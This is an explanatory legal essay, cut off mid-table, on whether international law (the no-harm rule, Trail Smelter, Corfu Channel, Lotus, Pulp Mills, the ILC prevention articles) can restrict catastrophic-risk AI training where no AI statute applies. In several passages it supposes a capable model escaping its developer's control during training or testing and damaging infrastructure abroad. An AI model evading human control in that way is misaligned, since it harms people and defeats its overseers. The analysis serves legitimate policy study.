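# Legal grounds for restricting catastrophic-risk AI training where no AI statute applies

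## How international law can bind states without a treaty on AI

No treaty limits the training of AI models, but some unwritten rules of international law bind every state, even on matters that nobody had in mind when the rules formed. Whether those rules can apply to a dangerous training run depends on what a run is, what existing AI statutes already do about it, and how a general rule comes to cover something new.

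A training run is the computation that produces an AI model before anyone deploys it. During the run, which often takes months and thousands of specialised chips, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how inputs become outputs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the large pre-training run as foundational because it builds general capabilities from a large amount of data. Smaller experimental runs may come before it and fine-tuning may follow. Regulators measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

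Most product regulation begins when a product reaches a customer. The argument for regulating AI earlier is that serious problems can arise before then. A developer may use an unreleased model inside the company. A thief may copy the weights, and nobody can recover the copies. A sufficiently capable model might also escape its developer's control during training or internal testing, in which case a decision about release would come too late. Earlier regulation is also practical because a large training run takes planning and a reserved stock of chips, so an authority could learn of it before it starts.

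One objection to restricting training in advance is that nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until someone has trained it. A rule that applies before training therefore has to rely on a proxy such as computing power, which the European Commission itself calls imperfect. Stopping a training run because of a forecast also prevents any good the model would have done. These objections concern whether a restriction is wise, not whether the law requires or permits one.

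### What the AI statutes reach

The best-known laws on the risks of the most capable models are the EU's AI Act and the "frontier" acts of California, New York and Illinois, all of which affect training in some way.

Article 2(8) of the *EU AI Act* (2024) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Read alone, this exclusion would cover a training run. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and providers of models with "systemic risk" are expected to assess and mitigate that risk throughout the lifecycle. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. A provider should therefore estimate its computing needs before the run begins and, if the estimate passes the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks.

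The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Recital 25 offers a way to reconcile the two by stating that the exclusion does not release a developer from the Act once a system produced by the research reaches the market. On that reading, the duties cover training because it leads to a marketed product. A company that never supplies its model in the Union could fall outside the Act, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal use as placing on the market, such as when the model is essential to a service for third parties.

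Even where the duties apply, the enforcement powers do not expressly include halting a training run. The European Commission's *Article 93*, which reproduces the Act's text as at 27 July 2026, lists what the Commission may request from a provider: compliance with certain documentation and representation duties, mitigation measures, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model from the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the market measures as the most extreme on the list. A lawyer might argue that a pause in training is a "mitigation measure", and the wording leaves room for that. But the Commission may request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and before a run starts there is no model to evaluate. The Commission can also fine a provider whose mitigation falls short, which might deter a reckless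 run but does not give the Commission the power to forbid one.

All three American acts define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The definition expressly covers development. The resulting duties are to publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents and make no misleading statements about the danger.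 The act has applied since 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

New York's RAISE Act requires a form of registration that at first looks closer to a licence. According to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons, but it need not say how dangerous the model is. A company that fails to file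 pays $1,000 a day. The office that receives the statement has no power to refuse a training run because of its risks.

Illinois has a similar filing rule. Its governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it is the first state act to require independent audits of frontier developers. Most of the act has not yet taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the general start date and 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit duties. In the Senate's engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the framework, reporting and transparency duties, but does not assess whether a planned run should go ahead.

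All three states enforce these duties with monetary penalties, up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. California's act allows injunctions only to protect employees who report dangers. The laws can restrain training only indirectly. If a company's own framework commits it to stop a training run at a certain warning sign and the company continues, the attorney general can sue for a penalty. But the company writes that framework and can change it by publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days.

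None of the four laws lets an authority forbid a training run because of its catastrophic potential. The American acts do not displace other laws that might allow this, since California, New York and Illinois all provide that the new duties add to existing ones.

The one relevant treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature in 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and largely excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use.

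### Where rules come from when no treaty covers the matter

Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court for disputes between states, is the usual starting point for identifying international law. It directs the Court to apply treaties, international custom and general principles of law, using judicial decisions and scholarly writings as aids in finding the rules. The Court's judgments bind only the parties to the case. Its advisory opinions, which answer legal questions from authorised bodies, are not binding. In practice, though, governments and later courts treat both as the best evidence of what the law is.

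No treaty deals specifically with AI training, but the UN Charter and the human rights covenants bind their parties whatever the technology. Treaties bind only the states that join them, so an advocate arguing for a duty on every state will usually turn to customary international law.

Customary international law has two elements: a general practice among states, and *opinio juris*, their acceptance that the practice is legally required or permitted. The classic statement of this test comes from the ICJ's 1969 judgment in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom obliged West Germany to divide the seabed by a line equidistant from the coasts, and cited some fifteen boundaries drawn that way. The Court required practice that was "extensive and virtually uniform", along with evidence that the states concerned had acted because they believed the law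 compelled them. It found no evidence of that belief. Repeating an act out of courtesy, convenience or tradition is not enough alone to make it law. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, restated the test in 2018 and added that each element must be proved separately.

A customary rule specifically about training runs is far from forming. Many states would have to restrict dangerous runs, or call for their restriction, because they believe the law requires it (*opinio juris*). A government that slows a project to protect its budget or reputation does not show that belief. States have also only begun to respond to AI incidents.

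The more promising argument applies a broad, existing customary rule to a new activity. The leading candidate is the no-harm rule, which requires a state to prevent significant harm to other states from activities on its territory or under its control. This rule is generally understood to cover new kinds of factory without new custom for each one, and the argument treats AI training the same way. A sceptic will answer that the rule developed around pollution and other physical harm whose causes were reasonably well understood, and that stretching it to a speculative danger from software creates a new rule. Much of the dispute over AI training is about whether this would apply the existing rule or create a new one.

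General principles of law are the third source. The Statute refers to principles recognised by "civilized nations", which lawyers now replace with "the community of nations". Good faith and the duty to repair damage caused by a wrongful act are standard examples. An advocate usually establishes a principle by showing that it is common to the world's main legal systems and that it can work between states. An advocate might point out that many national courts can restrain a dangerous activity before it injures anyone. Showing that this power can work between states is harder, because international courts generally need the defendant's consent to hear a case and most national courts do not. In its 2023 draft conclusions, the International Law Commission also accepted principles that form within the international system itself, but some states and scholars dispute that category.

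A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is a rule from which no state may depart, even by treaty. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the international community of states as a whole must accept both the rule and the ban on departing from it. In 2022 the International Law Commission published a non-exhaustive list of these norms: the bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery and torture, together with the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination. The list contains nothing on dangerous technology, and however terrible a breach would be, a rule on it would become peremptory only if states accepted it as such.

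An obligation *erga omnes*, or owed to all, is a duty to the international community as a whole. Ordinarily, a state complains about a breach of a duty owed to itself. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, however, the ICJ observed that some obligations concern every state, so each has a legal interest in their protection. It gave the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination as examples. Peremptory norms create obligations of this kind, but a duty can be owed to all without being peremptory. Whether a duty is owed to all has some bearing on who may complain about a danger that would fall on everyone at once, because no single state would be specially injured.

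### The Lotus judgment

The Lotus case gives the traditional answer to what follows when none of these sources yields a rule on an activity. In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the ICJ.

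France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule giving it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it could act unless a rule prohibited it. In 1927 the Court ruled for Turkey. It reasoned that international law rests on the will of independent states and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". The judges were evenly divided, and the president's casting vote decided the case.

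Lawyers derive the Lotus presumption from this passage, which holds that states may do whatever no rule of international law forbids. Under this presumption, a state may host a dangerous AI training run unless a treaty or custom prohibits it, and anyone who objects has to identify the prohibition. Judges of the ICJ have since criticised this reading of the passage.

Even on its own terms, the judgment supports AI developers less than it seems to. It concerned criminal jurisdiction over a collision, and the Court did not need to consider activities that endanger other countries. The presumption also applies only where no rule of international law covers the case, so it gives way to a general rule such as the no-harm rule. A state that wishes to ban training runs on its own territory can also rely on the same freedom as one that wishes to allow them.

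The judgment also addressed France's point that states rarely prosecuted foreign officers after collisions at sea. The Court replied that such abstention could prove a custom only if the states had felt a duty to abstain. By the same logic, if a hundred governments host no dangerous training runs but feel no duty to refuse them, their abstention does not show that hosting one is illegal.

### Why the duty falls on the state

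Customary international law does not normally bind a company that trains a model, because international law mainly binds states. It imposes some duties on individuals, chiefly for crimes such as genocide, but a private firm does not breach the rules discussed so far merely by starting a training run. The firm's conduct also does not automatically count as the conduct of the host state, the state on whose territory or under whose control the run takes place.

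International law affects a company indirectly, through what the host state does or fails to do about it. Many duties to prevent harm require due diligence, meaning reasonable effort in proportion to the risk, rather than a guaranteed result. A state can therefore breach its obligation by failing to regulate, inspect or stop a private activity that it knows is dangerous, even if it never ordered the activity.

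In *International Law for a Fragile World*, the international lawyer Sergey Sayapin doubts that this structure can cope with AI. He argues that international law presupposes identifiable actors and traceable decisions, whereas technological harm emerges from interactions among code, data, infrastructure and institutions in several countries. He wants due diligence to become a continuous duty to anticipate and manage risks, with compulsory risk assessments before high-impact systems go ahead. This is a proposal for reform and does not prove that states already owe such a duty.

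His diagnosis fits a model's deployment better than its training. A deployed model may run in dozens of countries, controlled by thousands of users. A large training run usually has one developer, a known set of data centres and a start date, and someone has to decide to begin it. A state can find the activity and the people responsible more easily at that stage than at any later one, although the path from the run to the harm remains hard to trace.

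### Three questions and an invented case

The legal arguments about restricting a run answer three different questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

To show that the host state must restrict a training run, an advocate needs a rule that imposes this duty and facts that bring the run within the rule. The Lotus presumption works against her because it treats states as free to act unless international law restricts them.

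International law presumes that a host state may restrict a training run on its territory, because control over activities there is central to sovereignty. The limits come from other obligations the state has accepted, such as investment treaties that protect foreign shareholders or human rights duties towards the people whose work it stops. A state with the power to ban a run may still have no duty to do so.

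If the host state does nothing, other states can always protest. Their other options depend largely on whether the host state has broken the law, to whom it owed the duty, and whether any court has jurisdiction. Even a clear breach would not entitle a neighbour to shut down the data centre by force. The Lotus judgment holds that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without a rule permitting it.

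In a hypothetical case, a company in State A plans a training run. Its own assessors put the chance that the run will lead to a global catastrophe at 1%. No law of State A covers the run. State B, which has no AI industry, objects.

The company can say that, at a 1% chance, the catastrophe will almost certainly not happen. Yet if the catastrophe were to kill a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, a 1% chance of it would amount to an expected loss of 8 million lives. The 1% figure is an expert judgement that cannot be checked against a record of earlier catastrophes, and State A may well argue that a guess cannot create a legal duty. But the estimate comes from the company that wants to go ahead, so it is hard to dismiss as a rival's exaggeration.

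State B's position is just as mixed. It has no competing developer to protect, and it would share the danger without having any say in the decision. But it has suffered no injury yet, and in a catastrophe it would suffer alongside everyone else.

If the company moved to California and were large enough, California's act would require it to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading statements about the risk. The act would still allow the company to start the run unless its framework treated a 1% chance of catastrophe as a reason to stop. State A lacks even these requirements, so when State B objects, State A's government can reply that no rule forbids the run. State B then has to identify a rule that already binds State A.

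## Trail Smelter, Corfu Channel and the duty to prevent cross-border harm

State B's best candidate for a legal ground is the no-harm rule, which comes largely from Trail Smelter, a dispute over fumes from a Canadian smelter, and Corfu Channel, a dispute over mines in Albanian waters. Both cases were decided after the injury had happened. State B wants to apply the rule to a danger that may never materialise, so it also needs the later work that extended the rule from injury to risk.

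### The smelter at Trail

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada ran a zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. In 1925 and 1927 it built two 409-foot stacks and greatly increased its output. By 1930 the plant was emitting about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month, and sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley onto farms and forests in Washington State. J. H. Stroh, a farmer, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes had done damage, and paid some farmers.

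The American government took up the matter in 1927, and a joint US-Canadian commission later valued the damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. Canada agreed to pay that sum in a 1935 convention, which also set up a tribunal with American and Canadian members and a Belgian chairman to deal with later damage. The tribunal wrote in *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (Reports of International Arbitral Awards, 1941) that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage. Canada had therefore consented to the tribunal and accepted much of the liability before the hearings began, whereas State A has done neither.

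Proving the later damage took years of measurement. Each government had installed automatic sulphur dioxide recorders along the valley, and scientists on both sides had exposed test plots of crops to the gas. The tribunal thought the expert witnesses were honest, but found that they disagreed on most questions of cause. American experts generally blamed the fumes for the poor state of the trees, while Canadian experts generally blamed insects, disease, drought, unwise logging and fire. Witnesses for both governments believed that surface winds carried the gas. The tribunal rejected this because the recorders often showed fumes arriving almost simultaneously at points many miles apart. It concluded that the gas travelled in a higher air stream and came down when, for example, the morning sun mixed the layers of air.

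On this evidence the tribunal found that fumes had reduced crop yields in each year from 1932 to 1936. It found no proof of crop damage in 1937, or of damage to orchards in any of these years. But once the United States had proved an injury, the tribunal was willing to estimate its cost. According to the case summary from InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the tribunal first awarded $78,000 for the damage between 1932 and 1937.

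The second award, of 1941, dealt with future harm. The tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so it relied on disputes between American states in the US Supreme Court and on a Swiss case between cantons about a shooting range. It drew from these the principle that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures another state by fumes. The principle applied only if the injury had serious consequences and was proved by clear and convincing evidence.

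The tribunal let the smelter, a lawful private business, stay open and wrote operating rules for it. The rules capped the plant's hourly sulphur emissions at a level that varied with the season, time of day, wind and air turbulence. The company had to cut emissions if a recorder near the border showed too much gas during the growing season while the wind was unfavourable, and to stop them when the air was too still to disperse the gas.

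An authority could regulate a training run in a similar way, letting it proceed under continuous testing and ordering a pause whenever a result exceeded a fixed threshold. But the tribunal could set its limits because it had years of readings from the valley, including those from a trial regime between the two awards. If it set a limit too high, some farmers would lose part of a harvest and the limit could be lowered. State B has no readings from earlier catastrophes, and after a global one nobody might be able to adjust the limits.

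### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The second dispute concerned naval mines rather than pollution. On 22 October 1946, British warships sailed through the strait between the Greek island of Corfu and the Albanian coast. Two destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain took the dispute to the ICJ. Albania accepted the Court's jurisdiction in a letter and later objected to it, but the Court ruled that the letter was binding.

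The Court never established who had laid the mines, and it refused to assume that Albania knew about them merely because they lay in its waters. But because a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible for outsiders, the Court accepted indirect evidence that left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines there. The Court concluded in 1949 that Albania must have known of the minefield and should have warned the ships.

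The judges derived this duty from several principles, including every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The word "knowingly" has caused argument ever since. In *La diligence due en droit international*, a proposal for new work by the International Law Commission, Ridings (2024) observes that the word appears in the English text of the judgment but has no equivalent in the French.

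Corfu Channel helps State B because the obligation protects the rights of other states, not only their right to be free of fumes or other environmental harm. Its facts are less helpful because Albania knew of live mines in a shipping lane, while State A would know only of a chance that a lawful computation would lead to something terrible. The judgment also limits what State B may do on its own. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the strait without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence, and the Court held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty.

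### How the rule came to cover risk

Neither ruling settled how much danger triggers the duty before any injury occurs. The International Law Commission took up the wider subject in 1978 and completed the part on prevention with its *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles, but states have not adopted them as a treaty, so they do not themselves bind State A. State B would cite them as evidence of customary international law. They are stronger evidence for the basic duty of prevention, which the ICJ has since confirmed for environmental harm, than for every procedural detail.

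Article 2 defines the risk that brings an activity within the articles to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The International Law Commission (2001) explained in its commentary that the threshold depends on the combined effect of the probability of an accident and the size of its impact. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be "serious" or "substantial". The Commission left out activities with a very low probability of merely significant harm because it did not want to burden virtually every activity. The definition clearly covers what the commentary calls ultrahazardous activities, where harm is unlikely but would be grave.

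If an activity meets this threshold, the articles require the host state to take several steps:

- authorise the activity in advance, including activities already under way when the state introduces the requirement;
- base the decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad;
- notify the states likely to be affected, pass on the available technical information, and wait up to six months for their response before deciding;
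- consult them, if any of them asks, with a view to agreeing on preventive measures.

A state that hears of a dangerous project without receiving notice may ask the host state to follow this procedure. If the host state refuses, the two must consult. During the consultations, the requesting state may ask the host state to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. State B could therefore ask for a pause in the run, but it could not insist on cancellation, because the Commission stated that affected states have no right to veto a project. The host state may also withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, and an AI company would probably claim that much of its information qualifies.

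All these steps rest on Article 3, which obliges the host state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or at least to minimise the risk. The Commission called this a duty of due diligence, and a state cannot use its own weak laws to excuse a lack of effort. In support, the commentary cites the Alabama arbitration of 1872, which arose because Britain had failed to stop warships for the Confederacy from being built and leaving during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. A special treaty governed the case, so it is not purely a precedent on customary law, but its reasoning counters State A's plea that none of its laws covers the run.

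Governments have occasionally accepted fault on this basis. In 1986, a fire at a warehouse belonging to Sandoz, a private company, sent chemicals into the Rhine. The Swiss government acknowledged that it had not exercised due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

### Pulp Mills and assessment before the activity starts

The ICJ gave the duty to assess a firmer basis in Pulp Mills (2010). Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina, and one was operating by the time of the judgment. Argentina complained that Uruguay had ignored the notification procedure in a 1975 treaty on the river and that the mill polluted the water. The Court agreed about the procedure but found that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. It considered a declaration that Uruguay had broken the treaty to be a sufficient remedy, and the mill stayed open.

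The judgment matters beyond that river because the Court also addressed general international law. It traced the duty of prevention to Corfu Channel and to the due diligence that a state owes in its territory. It held that a state must carry out an environmental impact assessment when a proposed industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, in particular to a shared resource. The assessment must come before the activity begins, and monitoring must continue afterwards. International law does not prescribe the assessment's contents, so each state decides them in its own legislation or permit procedure, taking into account the nature and size of the project.

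Five years later the Court held that Costa Rica had breached this duty by building a road along the San Juan River, close to Nicaragua, without first assessing the effects. It found a breach even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. State B can therefore allege a breach before a catastrophe occurs, provided that the duty to assess covers the kind of risk it fears.

That proviso causes difficulty because both cases concerned environmental damage, and an ordinary environmental assessment of a data centre would examine its electricity use, water use and noise. State A could complete one without considering what the model might do. State B would have to argue that the assessment must fit the danger, so that a project with a reported 1% chance of global catastrophe must have that risk assessed. This is a sensible extension of the Court's reasoning, but the Court has never adopted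 it.

### Expected harm in numbers

The Commission's test combines probability and magnitude, most simply by multiplying them. Suppose a chemical plant near a border has a 10% chance, over its lifetime, of an accident that would kill 20 people in the neighbouring state, so the expected loss is two lives. Few lawyers would doubt that the articles cover such a plant. The table compares it with the invented training run, first using the company's own estimate and then assuming that estimate is 10,000 times too high.

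| Activity | Chance of the accident | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant near a border | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Training run, company's estimate | 1% | 800 million | 8 million |
| Training run, estimate 10,000 times too high | 0.0001% | 800 million | 800 |

The run's expected loss would equal the plant's two lives only if the chance of catastrophe were one in 400 million. The run's figures include deaths in State A, which do not count as cross-border harm, but removing them changes little. If State A had 5% of the world's population and the deaths were evenly spread, the expected loss abroad at the company's estimate would still be 7.6 million lives.

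If a judge only multiplied the probability of harm by its size, anyone could bring any activity within the rule by describing a large enough disaster and giving it a tiny probability. The Commission did not want to regulate virtually everything, which suggests that a judge should ask whether the probability has a credible basis before considering the size of the harm. A stranger's claim of a one-in-a-billion danger would fail that first test, but the company's own estimate would probably pass.

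Even when the risk crosses the threshold, what State A must do still depends on a fair balance of interests. Article 10 of the Commission's text lists factors for that balance, including the degree of risk, the means of reducing it and the importance of the activity. State A may argue that the model could speed up medical research that would benefit people in State B. That argument deserves weight, but the company would have to support its forecast of benefits with evidence at least as good as it demands for the forecast of catastrophe.

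### "Physical consequences"

The clearest textual obstacle is Article 1, which limits the articles to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to exclude harm from monetary, economic and similar state policies. Under its commentary, the activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality without an intervening policy decision. In the commentary's example, the articles cover the risk that stockpiled weapons will explode by accident but not the risk that a government will use them in war.

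How this applies to a training run depends on what leads from the run to the harm. If a terrorist later obtains the model and uses it to design a pathogen, a human decision separates the run from the deaths, just as one separates the stockpile from the war. The same objection applies less strongly when the company itself decides to release a model that then causes harm, because the commentary refers to a policy decision, and a firm's commercial choice about its own product may not qualify as one.

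State B's case is strongest if the system might escape control during training or internal testing and damage power grids, hospitals or laboratories abroad. No person would have chosen that outcome, and the accident would resemble the explosion at the arms depot. State A can object that explosives explode because of their chemistry, while a computation injures people only through other machines connected to it. State B can reply that a computation is also a physical process and that deaths abroad are plainly physical harm. Neither point fully settles whether the harm would arise "in response to a natural law", a phrase the Commission's members wrote with factories, dams and reactors in mind.

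The words may matter less than they appear to, because they limit the articles but not necessarily custom. Ridings recounts that Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first special rapporteur on the subject, originally meant to cover all activities on a state's territory that cause loss or injury elsewhere, but that the Commission decided to confine the work to the physical environment. The Commission explained the phrase as a way to keep the subject manageable. A drafting choice made for that reason does not show that states are free to permit other kinds of harm. However, State B could not use the articles as direct evidence and would have to rely on the broader language of Corfu Channel.

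The articles cover harm in the territory of other states, whether or not they share a border, and, as the Institut de Droit International (2023) notes, harm to those states' ships and platforms on the high seas. If one state's company plans a training run and carries it out in a data centre in another state, both states could have jurisdiction. The commentary would then require them to comply individually and, where appropriate, jointly.

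### What State A must know and foresee

State A may say that it did not know what the company was doing. The Commission argued for years over how to treat that claim. Pemmaraju (2023), the special rapporteur who completed the project, recounts the debate in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. A 1989 draft made the duty depend on whether the state "knew or had means of knowing" of the activity. A later version presumed such knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary. Many developing countries objected, citing the gas disaster at an American-controlled chemical plant in Bhopal, India. They said that a host government might lack the means to understand what a foreign company was doing inside its borders.

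The final articles contain no presumption of knowledge. The commentary sets an objective test for risk, based on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, and adds a continuing duty to take appropriate measures to identify dangerous activities. A government therefore cannot avoid the rule by failing to look for such activities. The concern about Bhopal is still relevant when a court decides how much a particular state should have discovered, and it would help State A if it were a small state that only hosted a foreign company's chips.

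In the invented case, State B can largely remove the problem by sending State A a diplomatic note with the company's estimate attached, because State A would then know of the risk. State A could still argue that Corfu Channel requires knowledge of an act contrary to another state's rights, and that the training run is not such an act unless the catastrophe happens. Later cases support State B on this point, since Pulp Mills and the Costa Rica road case both require a state to act on a risk before anyone knows whether the harm will occur.

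A note does not settle whether harm is foreseeable, and under the commentary a state does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences. Nobody can list every way a new model might cause harm. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, which otherwise favours a duty of care for states, concedes that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms and that AI agents may act unpredictably. The law can still treat a kind of harm as foreseeable without a forecast of the exact sequence, just as an engineer may know that a dam could fail without knowing which crack will open first. The assessors in the invented case have identified loss of control as a danger and quantified the risk, so it would be difficult to call that outcome unforeseeable.

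The probability estimate can still be challenged. Under the commentary, a detrimental effect must be measurable by "factual and objective standards". The deaths would meet that requirement, but a probability drawn from expert opinion may not. If other competent assessors put the chance at practically zero, State A could argue that the properly informed observer has no settled view. Advocates of restriction would then turn to the precautionary principle, because without it, serious disagreement among experts supports a duty to investigate more readily than a duty to prohibit.

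### A general duty or a standard attached to particular rules

Lawyers also disagree about whether due diligence is a duty in its own right. Neil McDonald, in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (2019), argues that there is no general obligation of due diligence. In his view, an advocate must first find a specific rule, such as the one on cross-border environmental harm, and then ask whether it requires diligence. If he is right, State B must show that an existing rule about harm to other states covers harm from AI, not just that State A was careless.

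Besson's *Due Diligence in International Law* (2023) also analyses due diligence as a standard for performing some other obligation, but describes a general regime alongside the special ones for the environment, cybersecurity and human rights. The required care depends on the state's knowledge and capacity, its control over the source of the danger, the likelihood and severity of the harm, and the vulnerability of those exposed. On these factors, a state that hosts the data centre and has read the 1% estimate would owe a great deal of care. But State B must first establish an obligation to which the standard applies.

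Ridings, by contrast, suggests that due diligence can be seen as a general principle of law that takes specific forms in different fields, and she names AI development as a new field where it is relevant. She admits that the legal nature, scope and content of due diligence are not well defined, so she asks the Commission to study it.

Cyber operations are the closest analogy, because the harm there also passes through computers. Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias, in *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021), argue that states already have a patchwork of protective obligations that apply whatever technology an attacker uses, including the duty from Corfu Channel, the no-harm rule and human rights law, so there is no need to prove a new duty specific to cyberspace. The same argument would extend these obligations to AI training runs, even without state practice specific to AI.

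Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts through information technology, but it listed this as a voluntary norm. Britain later argued that listing it as voluntary counts against a binding cyber-specific rule, and New Zealand and Israel have also expressed doubts. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands accept that due diligence is binding. This disagreement makes it hard to claim *opinio juris* for a specific cyber rule.

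Coco and Dias still have the better answer for the invented case. Most of the governments' disagreement concerns hacking, data theft and disruption, where it is often unclear what right the victim state has lost, but there is no such doubt when a tenth of a country's population dies. McDonald's objection can also be answered on his own terms, because the no-harm rule is a specific rule that undoubtedly carries a standard of diligence. The remaining question is whether that rule protects people abroad only from harm that reaches them through the natural environment. There is little reason in principle to limit it that way, since Corfu Channel concerned explosives, but no court has yet applied the rule to a danger from software.

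### What diligence would require for a training run

Writers on AI have begun to apply the duty, mostly to systems in use. The Just Security article says that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow others to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. State B benefits from the inclusion of development. The article's proposals include rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what agents can do and human oversight of high-stakes decisions. It does not discuss forbidding a training run.

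*From Compute to Coercion*, a conference abstract, proposes that states meet their due diligence obligations by regulating the companies that supply computing power. These providers can identify their customers, keep records, report defined high-risk activity and, in some cases, suspend access. The abstract concerns cyber and influence operations that fall short of the use of force, and it does not claim that providers themselves owe a general duty under international law. Its method still suits a large training run, because the provider will usually know that a major customer is preparing one. If State A has data centres on its territory and a law that lets it demand such information, it will struggle to argue that it had no way to find out about the run.

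Identifying, assessing and reporting the run may not be enough if the chance of catastrophe is still 1% afterwards. State B can argue from Article 3 that prevention comes first and that minimising a risk means reducing it "to the lowest point", in the Commission's words. If no safeguard lowers the estimate, only refusing permission will. The stricter standard of care in the recent climate opinions would strengthen this argument. State A can answer that the Commission's project began, as Pemmaraju records, as an attempt to regulate dangerous activities without prohibiting them, and that a breach of the duty of prevention does not make the activity itself unlawful.

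If the rule covers AI, existing authority gives State B a strong claim to an assessment and consultation. Its claim that State A must refuse permission for the run is weaker, because no final ICJ judgment has ordered a state to forbid a private activity over a small chance of disaster. The rule does not prevent State A from refusing voluntarily. If State A allows the run without examining the estimate, State B can accuse it of failing to exercise diligence as soon as the run begins, but would still need a court with jurisdiction.

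## The 1996 nuclear weapons opinion and the limits of sovereignty

If a court refuses to extend the no-harm rule to software, State A falls back on the Lotus presumption that a sovereign state may do whatever no rule forbids. State B can then ask whether that freedom covers activities that might end humanity. Judges of the International Court of Justice examined this question most closely in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion to which all fourteen judges attached their own statements.

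### The question and the objections to it

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether international law ever "permitted" states to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The World Health Organization had asked a similar question in 1993, but the Court found it had no jurisdiction to answer it. Twenty-eight governments filed written statements on the Assembly's question.

The United States and several allies wanted the Court to decline to answer, arguing that the question was vague and abstract and that an answer could harm disarmament talks. The Court replied that it may answer abstract legal questions and would not have to write "scenarios" or evaluate complex technical information. Only Judge Shigeru Oda of Japan voted against answering. This matters to State B because governments would raise the same objections to a question about AI training, and because the Court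 can give an advisory opinion without State A's consent if the General Assembly asks for one.

Some governments also objected to the word "permitted", since it implied that a state needs permission. They cited the Lotus judgment and argued that opponents of nuclear weapons had to identify a rule prohibiting them. Other governments answered that a ruling about a collision at sea had no bearing on nuclear war. The Court avoided the dispute. It thought the burden of proof made little difference, because the nuclear powers that appeared before it either accepted or did not deny that humanitarian law, the body of rules on how states may fight, restricted them. It could not avoid the dispute so easily in a case about State A, which has accepted no restriction on AI training.

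### The Court's answers

The Court divided its reply into six parts.

| Part | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | No treaty or custom specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| B | No treaty or custom bans their threat or use completely and for all states | 11 to 3 |
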